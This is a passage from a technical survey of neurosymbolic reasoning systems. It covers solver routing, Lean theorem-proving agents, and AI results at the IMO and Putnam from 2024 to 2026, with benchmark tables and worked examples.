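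The hand-written tactics matter more. When Li and colleagues gave LIPS larger random selections of its scaling tactics, its success rate kept rising, so how many problems it can solve depends on how many tactics people have written. It also handles only inequalities with a finite number of real variables and one conclusion. The control flow did carry over. LIPS still repeats a cycle that its designers fixed in advance, with symbolic programs and a language model each doing a set job.

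### What AlphaCodium takes for granted

AlphaCodium requires less from its domain. Ridnik and colleagues didn't have to build a language or an engine, or train a model, because programming languages and interpreters already exist and general-purpose models can already write code. But AlphaCodium does assume that the answer is a program, and that the problem comes with some input-output examples known to be right.

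Many programming jobs, such as making a website easier to use, come with no public tests. On such jobs, AlphaCodium's model would have no test examples to explain in its second stage, and the repair stage for public tests would have nothing to run. The test anchors would be weakened most, because every anchor would come from a test the model wrote itself.

The other assumption fails for mathematical proofs. Another 2025 Putnam problem sets *b*₀ = 0 and defines each later term by *b*ₙ₊₁ = 2*b*ₙ² + *b*ₙ + 1. The task is to prove that, for every *k* ≥ 1, the difference between the term numbered 2ᵏ⁺¹ and twice the term numbered 2ᵏ is divisible by 2²ᵏ⁺² but not by 2²ᵏ⁺³. A program can easily check *k* = 1. Since *b*₂ = 4 and *b*₄ = 2,776, the difference is 2,768, or 16 × 173, which is divisible by 16 but not by 32. But checking more values, however many, would not prove the claim for every *k*.

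A designer could adapt AlphaCodium by having the model write Lean proofs instead of Python programs and replacing the interpreter with Lean's checker. The repair loop would still work, since the model could read an error message and try again. The generated tests and anchors would be unnecessary, because a proof that passes the checker needs no further tests, provided the formal statement is right.

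### Fixed order and fixed representation

Most of these limits come from fixing the representation, meaning the formal language and the engine that works on it, rather than from fixing the order in which the parts act. AlphaGeometry's designers fixed both in advance. A planner that chooses the next step while the system is running removes only the fixed order.

Let *L* be the set of problems that the language can state, and let *R* be the set that the engine could prove if it received the right constructions and enough time. Whatever order the parts act in,

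```
solved problems  ⊆  L ∩ R
```

A better order can bring the system closer to solving everything in *L* ∩ *R*, but it cannot add a problem to either set. The 50 IMO geometry problems give an idea of the sizes involved:

| | In the language | Solved | Most that better planning could add | Beyond any planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 33 | 27 | 6 | 17 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 44 | 42 | 2 | 6 |

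For both systems, the problems that the language can't state outnumber the additional problems a perfect planner could solve by about three to one. The result for InternGeometry, the agent that chooses its own moves, is consistent with this, since the six problems it missed are the six that AlphaGeometry2's language can't state.

Designers can enlarge *L* by giving a planner several solvers with different languages. The extra coverage would come from the added solvers, and a fixed procedure that tried each solver in turn would cover the same problems but take more computing time.

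### The olympiads from 2024 to 2026

The IMO mixes algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, so it is a good test of how widely these systems apply. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes an attempt with two formal systems. AlphaGeometry2 proved the geometry problem. AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. AlphaProof's language model learned by reinforcement, trying to prove or disprove millions of statements, and it kept training during the contest on variations of the contest problems.

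People had translated all six problems by hand. The systems solved one within minutes and took up to three days on the others, while human contestants get two 4.5-hour sessions. The systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics.

A year later, Google DeepMind entered a single general-purpose model. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model worked from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and solved five of the six problems within 4.5 hours, for 35 points. Its "parallel thinking" explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before answering. They also mention that the model had extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to consult, and general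 advice on IMO problems in its instructions.

Google DeepMind described the approach as "based purely on natural language". The model had no symbolic solver to call, so its result does not show that flexible planning over solvers beats a fixed pipeline. The company had removed the formal language, the engine and the fixed order together, and had also moved to a newer, specially trained model, so the result cannot show how much any one change contributed. To measure the value of planning, an experimenter would have to run one model twice with the same solvers and computing time, once in a fixed order and once with the model choosing which solver to call and when.

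The result is better evidence about representation. A model that works in ordinary language can be given any problem without someone translating it first, but its proofs can't be checked automatically. IMO coordinators graded the 2025 solutions, whereas Lean's checker can verify an AlphaProof proof line by line. The model still failed to solve one combinatorics problem, so the need for a formal language wasn't the only thing that made combinatorics hard.

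By the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, AI systems had reached full marks. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in a family from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems for 42 points. Huawei's Celia also scored 100%, according to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. RedNote said that the companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, that the rules banned human help during the test, and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

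InternetUA adds that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Axiom, the maker of AxiomProver. All four scored 42, the maximum. With so many systems earning full marks, IMO scores can no longer rank their designs. Comparing fixed and planned systems would require harder problems or a strict limit on computing time.

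## How can a system choose its solver at run time?

A system with several solvers can save computing time by predicting which one will do best on a problem and running only that one. Rice's *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975) set out the general problem. COSEAL, a network of researchers in the field, defines it on its web page *Algorithm Selection*. Given a set of problems, a distribution over them, a set of algorithms, and a measure *m*(*i*, *a*) of how well algorithm *a* does on problem *i*, the task is to find the rule, or router, *s* that assigns an algorithm *s*(*i*) to each problem and gives the best average of *m*(*i*, *s*(*i*)) over the distribution.

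### A portfolio of solvers

The classic example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula over true-or-false variables, such as (*x* or not *y*) and (*y* or *z*), and a solver must find values that make it true or show that none exist. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) ran seven solvers on formulas from earlier SAT competitions, with a limit of 1,200 seconds each. The table gives results for four of the seven, as shares of the formulas that at least one solver could solve.

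| Solver | Random formulas | Hand-made | Industrial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% | 73% |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62% | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% | 57% |
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% | 50% |

Someone who had to commit to one solver would pick March_dl04 and fail on more than half of the industrial formulas. SATzilla keeps a portfolio, meaning a set of solvers and a procedure for choosing among them. Its version for the full mixture works like this:

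1. Run March_dl04 for five seconds and then a second solver, SAPS, for two. The first run alone solves 43% of the formulas.
2. Measure 48 features of the formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables and the progress of very short trial runs. If this takes more than 60 seconds, give up and run a preset backup solver.
3. Predict each solver's running time from the features, using a regression fitted to past runs.
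4. Run the solver with the shortest predicted time. If it crashes, run the next best.

On the mixture, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds per formula, including the time it took to choose a solver, compared with 389 for March_dl04. Its versions won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition.

Predicting running times is better than predicting a label for the best solver, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal solvers wastes almost no time. Removing a solver can also improve a portfolio, since the predictions are imperfect and every extra solver is another chance to choose badly. For the mixture, the automatic selection dropped Rsat, which solved 70% of the formulas on its own, and kept Kcnfs06, which solved 50%. Rsat's results were close to Minisat's in every category, so including it would have added little.

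SAT solvers all read the same input format, but Pyke, Prover9 and Z3, which language-model systems use, each have their own formal language. Choosing a solver therefore also determines which formal language the model has to write.

### What a router can gain

Suppose the workload contains several types of problem. Let *w*(*d*) be the share of type *d*, let *a*(*d*, *s*) be the accuracy of solver *s* on that type, and let *r*(*d*, *s*) be the fraction of type *d* that the router sends to *s*. Then the expected accuracies are:

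```
one fixed solver s:   A_s = Σ_d  w(d) · a(d, s)
router:               A_R = Σ_d  w(d) · Σ_s  r(d, s) · a(d, s)
```

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, supply figures for these formulas. They had GPT-4 translate three sets of logic problems into three formal languages. In PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from facts and rules, and in LogicalDeduction it is to find the order of a row of objects. Pyke ran the logic programs, which consist of facts and if-then rules. Prover9 handled first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there exists", and Z3 handled Boolean satisfiability.

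| | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | Logical-Deduction | Formula, equal shares | Measured on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming | 93.6% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| First-order logic | 98.8% | 95.5% | 42.0% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Satisfiability | 80.6% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| Best language for each set | 98.8% | 95.5% | 90.0% | 94.8% | – |
| GPT-4 chooses | 99.8% | 96.0% | 91.3% | 95.7% | 96.0% |

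The mixture had 100 problems from each set, and the formula predicts the measured scores to within a point. Letting GPT-4 choose the language for each problem gained 16 points over the best single language. (The abstract puts the gain at 25%, but that is the gap to a random choice of language, which scored 70.7%.)

We can also use the formula to work out how often a router has to pick the right language. Suppose it picks the best language for a problem's set with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Those two average 65.9% accuracy over the three sets, so the router's expected accuracy is 65.9 + 28.9*q*. It beats first-order logic, the best fixed choice, once *q* passes about 45%. Random choice already gives a *q* of 33%, so the router doesn't have to be very accurate here.

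Routing helps much less when most of a system's problems are of one type. If 90% of the problems came equally from PrOntoQA and ProofWriter and only 10% from LogicalDeduction, first-order logic alone would score 91.6% and a perfect router 96.4%.

### The best solver depends on the model

Accuracy in these tables depends on both the solver and how well the model writes the solver's language. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, separated the two by running four language models with Z3, Prover9 and Pyke on the same problems, with one worked example and no repair. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o scored 95.7% with Prover9 and 74.2% with Z3, while Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 62.5% with Prover9 and 91.0% with Z3. On FOLIO, a set that experts wrote in natural English, Gemini scored 50.0% with Prover9 and 25.5% with Z3. A fixed rule that sent all deduction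 problems to one solver would not have suited both models.

Much of the difference came from syntax. Only 75% of GPT-4o's translations for Z3 ran, compared with 97% for Prover9. Pyke was no use on FOLIO because it has no built-in way to write "either A or B, but not both". These results go out of date quickly. When Lam and colleagues reran an earlier Z3 system on ProofWriter, the share of programs that ran fell from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 kept leaving out a closing bracket.

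Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, repeated the comparison with seven models, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and eight prompt styles. Averaged over PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, accuracy ranged from 45.8% for Pyke's language to 65.3% for first-order logic. They tested two notations for first-order logic, both eventually passed to Prover9, and the results differed by five points, which is not much larger than the error bars. The ranking varied by model. Llama-8B averaged 6.8% with answer set programming (a relative of logic programming) and 54.9% with one of the first-order logic notations.

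Stronger models needed the solvers less. DeepSeek-V3 reached 99.8% with its best chain-of-thought run and 100% with its best solver run, so a router could improve very little on these problems. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that solvers help weaker models, and help with problems that require repeated backtracking, such as hard logic-grid puzzles. A good router should therefore be able to choose no solver.

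### Classify, route, formalise, solve

The fullest test of routing between solvers is a framework that Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, built around four engines. A person still chose the solver for each dataset in Logic-LM, whereas here the system receives only a block of ordinary text. It goes through these stages:

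1. **Decompose and classify.** A language model counts the problems in the text, gives each one a type, and splits it into named parts. A deduction problem, for example, becomes premises, a hypothesis and answer options.
2. **Route.** The model receives the list of problems and solvers and writes a plan that links each problem to one solver. Logic programming goes to Pyke, first-order logic to Prover9, constraint satisfaction to MiniZinc, and checks on whether a case meets a set of conditions to Z3. If nothing fits, the router can create a module that uses only the language model.
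3. **Formalise.** The model translates the parts into the chosen solver's language. If the solver returns a syntax error, the model tries again.
4. **Solve and translate back.** The solver runs, and the model matches its output to one of the answer options.

Suppose the text says that Charlie is green, that green people are blue and that blue people are rough, and asks whether Charlie is rough. The first stage labels this as logic programming, the second picks Pyke, and the third writes something like this:

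```
fact:    green(Charlie, True)
rules:   green($x, True) >>> blue($x, True)
         blue($x, True)  >>> rough($x, True)
query:   rough(Charlie, True)
```

Pyke puts Charlie in place of $x, derives that Charlie is blue and then that Charlie is rough, and the model answers "true".

Xu, Beckmann and colleagues tested the framework on 2,304 problems from five datasets, which they shuffled into one mixed set. The seven-object version of LogicalDeduction supplied the constraint problems. For Z3 they used pairs of patients and clinical trials, where the question is whether the patient qualifies. The scores for GPT-4o, with one attempt per problem, were:

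| Dataset | Problems | Solver | Direct prompting | Direct, with routing hint | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 500 | Pyke | 82.2% | 91.6% | 99.4% |
| ProofWriter | 600 | Pyke | 45.5% | 60.3% | 94.7% |
| FOLIO | 204 | Prover9 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 69.1% |
| LogicalDeduction | 700 | MiniZinc | 67.3% | 74.4% | 95.6% |
| Clinical trials | 300 | Z3 | 71.3% | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| Mixed | 2,304 | all four | 65.1% | 75.1% | 92.1% |

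The router chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time. For the routing hint in the fifth column, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues added the router's output to the prompt but had GPT-4o answer by itself. The hint alone accounted for 10 points of the 27-point gap between direct prompting and the full framework, and the formalisation and solvers accounted for the other 17.

In the 98% figure, the "expected" solver is the one the researchers had assigned to the dataset, which may not be the one that works best. The classification prompt also came close to describing the test sets. For the type that goes to Z3, it asks the model to fill in fields called "trial description" and "sample description", which makes the clinical trial problems easy to recognize. Problems from outside the five datasets would probably be harder to route.

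On LogicalDeduction, the framework did better on puzzles with seven objects than on those with three, although the smaller puzzles are easier. When it got the smaller puzzles wrong, the first stage had often assigned the wrong problem type. Xu, Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the shorter text contains fewer clues that the puzzle is a constraint problem.

### Where choosing the right solver was not enough

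On FOLIO, the solver route did better than plain prompting but scored seven points below GPT-4o with the hint. First-order logic is harder to write than if-then rules, and FOLIO's problems draw on real-world knowledge. A general weakness described by Lam and colleagues may also matter here: if a text mentions "people like Mark" without stating that Mark is human, a prover cannot infer it as a person or a language model would. A router that compared actual results would have left FOLIO to the model and solved about 14 more problems. This would have raised the mixed score only to 92.7%, because FOLIO is 9% of the mixture.

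In the same comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model chose the expected solver 99.3% of the time, but the framework scored only 73.4%, mostly because the model often wrote formal code that did not run. Its direct-prompting scores are implausibly low. On PrOntoQA, where every answer is true or false, it scored 7.8%, while guessing would give 50%. Beiser and colleagues got up to 98% from the earlier DeepSeek-V3 with plain prompting on one of their datasets. The most likely explanation is a problem with the answer format, so the framework's lead over these baselines means little.

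Smaller models could route but could not formalise:

| Model | Expected solver chosen | Best score without solvers | Framework | Framework after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 48.7% | 8.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.7% | 60.8% | 12.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 92.9% | 56.0% | 26.2% | 59.6% |

Invalid formal code caused 60% to 80% of these models' errors. Qwen-2.5-7B chose solvers about as well as GPT-4o but scored zero on all three deduction datasets. Fine-tuning on 5,125 of GPT-4o's working formalisations helped a great deal, but only Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B then beat its best score without solvers. In Gong's tests on symbolic mathematics, some models likewise scored 100% by themselves but 0% with a solver, because they couldn't break the problem into the structured form the solver needed.

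To measure what routing contributes, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues assigned solvers at random, and GPT-4o's score fell from 92.1% to 29.0%. This is a weak baseline, because it shows only that wildly unsuitable solvers fail, which nobody doubted. If each of the four solvers was equally likely, a quarter of the problems still reached the right one, which accounts for about 23 points. The other three-quarters must then have scored only about 8%, well below guessing. In these cases the solver module received the raw text of a problem it was not designed for.

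A much better baseline would send every problem to the best single solver. In Wang and colleagues' test, that baseline scored 79.7%, 16 points below the router. Xu, Beckmann and colleagues did not report this baseline, so the advantage over a well-chosen fixed solver is unknown on their mixture of problems. Z3 would be the obvious candidate because it can express rules, quantifiers and ordering constraints.

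### Three problems at once

People often ask several things in one message, so Xu, Beckmann and colleagues also joined the mixed problems at random into groups of three and counted a group as correct only if all three answers were right. The framework got 54.4% of the groups right, while GPT-4o with chain-of-thought and no hint got 27.3%.

If the framework solved each problem in a group as reliably as it did on its own, it would get all three right about 78% of the time (0.921³). Differences in difficulty don't affect this figure, because the grouping was random. The 24-point shortfall must come from handling the problems together. It would arise if accuracy per problem dropped to about 82%, or if something went wrong with the whole group 30% of the time.

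Direct prompting had almost no such shortfall. GPT-4o's 65.1% on single problems predicts 27.6% for three, and it scored 24.5% with plain prompting and 27.3% with chain-of-thought. So the model can handle three problems in one prompt, and the loss probably arises in the stages that the framework adds. In a group, the first stage has to find where each problem begins and ends, and a single plan has to cover all three, so one bad split or malformed plan can spoil several answers. The routing hint also helped less, raising the plain-prompting score by 2.5 points, compared with ten on single problems. However, when GPT-4o received the framework's formalisations and reasoned over them itself, it scored 38.2%, more than the 32% that its single-problem score in that setup predicts, so the experiment doesn't settle which stage failed.

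The framework chooses a solver at run time, but its stages are fixed. Every problem goes through classification, routing, formalisation and solving in that order, and the router writes the whole plan before any solver runs. If Prover9 cannot find a proof, the framework does not send the problem to Z3. In the notation used earlier, the pipeline is *k* = *R*(*x*) followed by a fixed *F_k*.

### Routers that learn from results

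Many routers choose a solver based on what their designers believe each one is good at. *SymbolLKG* (2026) turns a problem into a graph and picks Z3 if the graph contains many constraints, or Prover9 if it consists mostly of rules without numbers. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes a classifier that sends algebra to the symbolic algebra program SymPy and word problems to a small language model.

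Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained the router in *AlgoPilot* on outcomes, which brings it closer to SATzilla. The router, SteerLM, picks one of five methods: reasoning in words, writing code, constraint solving, classical planning or numerical optimisation. It also decides whether the problem needs a written guide to the formalisation. If so, a model trained for that method (a GuideLM) writes one, listing for example the variables, objective and constraints. An unmodified general model then produces and runs the solution.

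To train SteerLM, Hao and colleagues ran each training problem under every method, several times, and recorded how often each one succeeded. Leaving out smaller terms, the reward for a choice is:

```
reward = 0.7 · S₁ + 0.3 · (S₁ − S_base)
```

*S*₁ is the success rate of the method SteerLM ranks first, and *S*_base is the success rate of the default method, the one paired with the problem's original dataset. If the default works 60% of the time and another method works 80% of the time, choosing the default scores 0.42 and choosing the other scores 0.62. Under Xu, Beckmann and colleagues' measure of routing accuracy, the better choice would count as a mistake.

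With Qwen3-8B in every role, AlgoPilot raised average accuracy over 13 benchmarks from 38.4% to 72.9%, and beat GLM-5, the best large model tested with prompting alone, by 11.7%. This is a much better result for an 8-billion-parameter model than the collapses above. The gain includes the effect of the guides as well as the routing. Hao and colleagues split their 22,000 problems at random into training and test sets, so the test contains the same 66 kinds of problem as the training data. A router that learns from results has no basis for choosing a solver for kinds of problem that were missing from its training data.

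### Switching only after a failure

A router has to choose a solver before it has any results from that solver. A system can instead start with a default that takes little compute and change its approach only if the default fails. SATzilla does this when a solver crashes, and Logic-LM falls back on reasoning in words when its formal code never runs.

DUPLEX (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a planning system for robots, changes which language model it uses. It begins with what the paper calls the fast system, in which Qwen3-8B reads the task and lists the objects, their starting state and the goal in a fixed format. A script turns the list into a PDDL problem file, so the syntax is always correct. For a request to put an apple on a plate, the file names the apple, the plate and the table, states that the apple starts on the table, and gives the apple on the plate as the goal. The Fast Downward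 planner then looks for a plan.

If the planner fails, the slow system starts. GPT-4o reads the task and the planner's error message and corrects the problem file, and then the planner runs again. This repeats until the planner finds a plan. A typical fault is a missing fact, such as that a running microwave's door is closed.

| | LLM+P with GPT-4o | Fast system only | Full DUPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
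| Eight planning-competition domains | 71.9% | 83.8% | 97.5% |
| Four household domains | 20.0% | 50.9% | 83.5% |

The slow system solved about 85% of the tasks the fast system failed in the competition domains and 66% in the household ones. The largest gains came where facts were missing from the file. In Floortile, the painting domain on which the original LLM+P scored zero, the fast system solved 30% of the tasks and the full system solved 85%.

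The large model ran on only some tasks, and nobody had to predict which would be hard. The ablation removes GPT-4o and the repair loop together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the larger model and how much from the planner's messages. The household results also come from only 12 different tasks, each run 50 times. DUPLEX still needs an expert to write the domain file, and Hua and colleagues warn that the repair loop may be too slow for real-time robot control.

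The control flow is as fixed as Logic-LM's. Gong describes it as hard-coded to two phases, and the planner is Fast Downward before and after the switch. Like Logic-LM's repair loop, the system does not detect a mistake that leaves the problem solvable, so if Qwen3-8B writes the wrong plate as the goal, the problem is never passed to GPT-4o.

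## What happens when the model plans the whole course of the work?

A router has to commit before any solver has run. A system can avoid this by running a language model in a loop with the solvers as its tools:

1. The harness gives the model the problem, a description of each tool and the history of the work so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning, then either calls a tool or submits an answer.
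3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
4. The loop returns to step 1 until a checker accepts the answer or the budget runs out.

A tool can be a solver, a search engine for known theorems or another language model. The model receives each result before it chooses its next step, so it can change its plan. In the earlier notation this is *next* = *P*(*h*), with the language model as *P*. InternGeometry is a geometry agent that works this way. People still choose the tools, the stopping rule and how much of *h* the model receives.

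### Earlier systems that chose the next step while running

The idea is much older than language models. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s, had separate modules for syllables, words and phrases. Each module wrote its guesses to a shared data store called the blackboard. A module could act whenever the blackboard held something it could use, and a scheduler ran whichever action looked most promising. A confident guess at a word anywhere in the sentence could therefore set off a search for its neighbours. The order of actions depended on the state of the work, but people had written the scheduler's rules.

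In ReAct (2022), a language model chooses each step as it goes. It writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, and reads the result before continuing. HuggingGPT and Chameleon (both 2023) give the model many more tools, including other AI models, search engines and Python programs. In both, the model writes its plan before the system carries it out, so they are closer to routers that write long plans than to ReAct's loop.

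*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) still classes ReAct as a pipeline, because a hand-written prompt imposes the loop. It reserves the term "model-native" for models that learn during training when to plan and when to call a tool, such as OpenAI's o3. Most agents of 2026 combine the two approaches, running a model trained to use tools inside a loop that people wrote.

### Constraint solvers as tools

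The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting language models to other programs. *MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) uses it to give a model access to constraint solvers. Four of the model's six tools clear the formalisation or add, replace or delete one item in it, such as a variable or a constraint. The other two display the formalisation and run the solver. The system checks the result of every edit, and if the check fails, it rejects the edit and returns an error message. In Logic-LM, by contrast, the model receives error messages only after it has written the whole formalisation.

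In MCP-Solver, the model plans its edits, but a person chooses the solver (MiniZinc, PySAT or Z3) for each session with a command-line setting. Szeider considered leaving the choice to the model but decided against it, because instructions for all three solvers would use more tokens and might confuse the model.

Szeider prints three conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used these tools. In one, the user asks for six queens and five knights on a 6-by-6 chessboard, such that no piece threatens any other. The solver returned this board after 21 seconds:

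```
.  K  .  Q  K  Q
.  Q  .  .  K  .
.  K  .  .  Q  .
Q  K  Q  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

The answer is wrong. In the top row, a queen stands beside a knight and threatens it. For the rule that queens may not threaten knights, the model had written constraints only for squares a knight's move apart, which repeats the rule that knights may not threaten queens. Every edit passed the checks, and the model then reported that no queen threatened a knight. The puzzle is also inconsistent, because it allows two queens in one row if a knight stands between them, but those queens would threaten the knight. The model did not point this out. Letting a model choose its next step does not protect against a wrong formalisation if none of its tools can detect the error.

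Szeider's package includes a possible remedy, a second model that receives only the problem, the formalisation and the solution, and judges whether they agree. By default, the run ends after this judgement, even if the verdict is "incorrect". Szeider does not present these tests as rigorous benchmarks. *CP-Agent* (2025) takes the opposite approach to tools, giving its agent general-purpose Python and putting the specialised knowledge of constraint solving in the prompt.

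### A coding agent with a proof checker

The fullest early test of the idea comes from theorem proving. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, took Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, ran it with the model Claude Opus 4.5, and added tools for writing proofs in Lean:

- **Lean access.** The agent can read error messages, list what remains to be proved at any point in a proof, and try several next steps there.
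- **Theorem search.** The agent can look up results in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which reduces the risk of citing theorems that don't exist.
- **An informal prover.** Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof in ordinary language, and a verifier, also Gemini 3 Pro, examines it three times. If any of the three checks fails, the writer gets the criticism and tries again, for up to 20 rounds.
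- **A discussion partner.** The agent can describe an obstacle to another language model and ask for ideas.

The agent decides when to use each tool, but the informal prover is itself a fixed pipeline that always runs its steps in the same order.

Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, working from Lean statements that the Seed-Prover team had already written. AxiomProver had also solved all 12, while Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 and Aristotle solved ten. Liu, Zhou and colleagues allowed about $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, or $1,800 in all. They describe these amounts as a guide to relative effort, not exact accounts. A5, the problem about up-and-down patterns, took Numina-Lean-Agent 34 hours and AxiomProver under nine, but Numina-Lean-Agent ran nothing in parallel.

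In the ablation, the agent solved four problems without the informal prover and 11 with it. That gain is weak evidence about planning, because the informal prover added a second strong model. The agent solved a twelfth problem, A5, only after Liu, Zhou and colleagues added sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model that each take on one part of the job. This second gain comes from a single problem, which also got twenty times the usual budget.

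Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, tested how much of this equipment was necessary. Their system is a plain loop in which the model edits a proof file, gets Lean's response to every edit and can search the library. With Opus 4.5 and no second model, h1 solved seven of the 12 problems, compared with four for Numina-Lean-Agent without its informal prover. With GPT-5.2, h1 solved all 12 for $565, including A5 for $81.52. The A5 results are not directly comparable, because Numina-Lean-Agent used Opus 4.5 as its main model and consulted GPT-5.2 only for a hint, but they suggest that GPT-5.2's mathematical ability mattered more on that problem than the sub-agents did.

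### Why the designers put structure back

Liu, Zhou and colleagues set out to avoid task-specific pipelines, but they added structure in two places. One was in A5, where the hardest step is to show that alternating patterns (up, down, up, down and so on) fit the most orderings. The agent got stuck on this lemma in several attempts. The researchers suspected that its history had grown too long, because they had noticed that the model followed instructions much less reliably in long contexts. They gave the lemma to a sub-agent with its own history, which repeatedly got an informal hint from GPT-5.2 and tried to turn it into Lean until the proof succeeded.

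Their explanation was a conjecture, but Moalla and colleagues later measured something close to it. Their loop regularly condenses the history into a short summary of proved facts and failed approaches, then continues from the summary. They varied how many turns the model could take before this reset, using two sets of 100 problems, one from Putnam contests and one of advanced algebra:

| Turns before a reset | Putnam problems solved | Algebra problems solved |
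|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

The model loses too much of its own work when its history is reset after every turn. But it solves fewer problems with a reset every 200 turns than with one every ten, even though rereading a long history takes little compute. InternGeometry also did far worse with its full history than with a compressed one, so the harm from long histories is not limited to Lean.

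The second addition was a blueprint, a written plan that lists the definitions a proof needs, the intermediate lemmas and the final theorem, and shows how these depend on one another. Without one, Claude Code often committed to an awkward formulation of the theorem and then ran into dead ends. The agent revises the blueprint as it works. If Lean's errors suggest that a lemma is false, too vague or too big, the agent can add an assumption, reword the statement or insert a missing step.

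One revision appears in the formal proof of a 2025 result on Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of inequalities about integrals. The theorem puts an upper bound on a certain constant, and one lemma covered the degenerate case of a space with zero dimensions. Its right-hand side contained the factor

```
‖L⁻¹‖^(β/2)
```

where *L* is a linear map on the space and β can be any number from zero up. On a space with no dimensions, every linear map has norm zero. If β is positive, the factor is zero and so is the whole right-hand side, while the left-hand side is positive. The lemma was therefore false, and no amount of searching could have proved it. The agent added the assumption β = 0, with a comment explaining that the inequality needs it. In that case the factor is 0⁰, which Lean defines as 1, and the lemma can hold. The published main theorem assumes that the space has at least one dimension,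 so the degenerate case no longer arises there.

A prover given a fixed statement can only try to prove or disprove it. Letting an agent rewrite lemmas is useful but risky, because the agent may end up proving something other than the theorem. *AIProver* (2026) reports 173 files in which this happened, out of 509 attempts.

A mathematician and a Lean expert worked with the agent, writing hints and editing the blueprint. In under two weeks of intermittent work they produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean, and the agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems by itself. It also failed completely on one part because of a conversion between two of Lean's number types, which a paper on the subject would never mention. Once the workflow handled such conversions in advance, the agent finished the proof.

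### Splitting a lemma after a failure

AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system for open problems, gives the clearest record of an agent changing its plan. For *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine.

One of the nine is problem 125. Let *A* be the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums *a* + *b* make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to *N*, for every large *N*. Counting cannot settle it. Up to *N* there are roughly *N*^0.63 numbers in *A* and *N*^0.5 in *B*, which gives *N*^1.13 pairs, more than enough to cover everything. The agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and could call AlphaProof as a tool, went about it like this:

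1. It set the answer to "no" and wrote a plan with four lemmas. Three were about sizes, and the fourth stated that the share falls to zero.
2. It called AlphaProof on all four. After ten minutes AlphaProof had proved the three size lemmas and failed on the fourth.
3. It judged the fourth lemma too large and split it. One new lemma finds powers with 3^*k* close to 4^*m*, and another bounds the gaps between sums at those scales. The original lemma then had to follow from these two.
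4. After four more edits it called AlphaProof again, which proved all six lemmas in under three minutes.

The split works because the sums leave a gap when 3^*k* and 4^*m* are both close to *N*. The largest member of *A* below 3^*k* is 1 + 3 + … + 3^(*k*−1), which is about *N*/2. The largest member of *B* below 4^*m* is about *N*/3. Their sum is at most about 5*N*/6, and the next member of either set is near *N*, so no sums fall between there and *N*. Applying this argument at many scales thins out the sums until their share reaches zero.

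A fixed order could have included a rule such as "if a lemma fails, split it", but not the particular split, which depends on powers of 3 and 4 lying close together.

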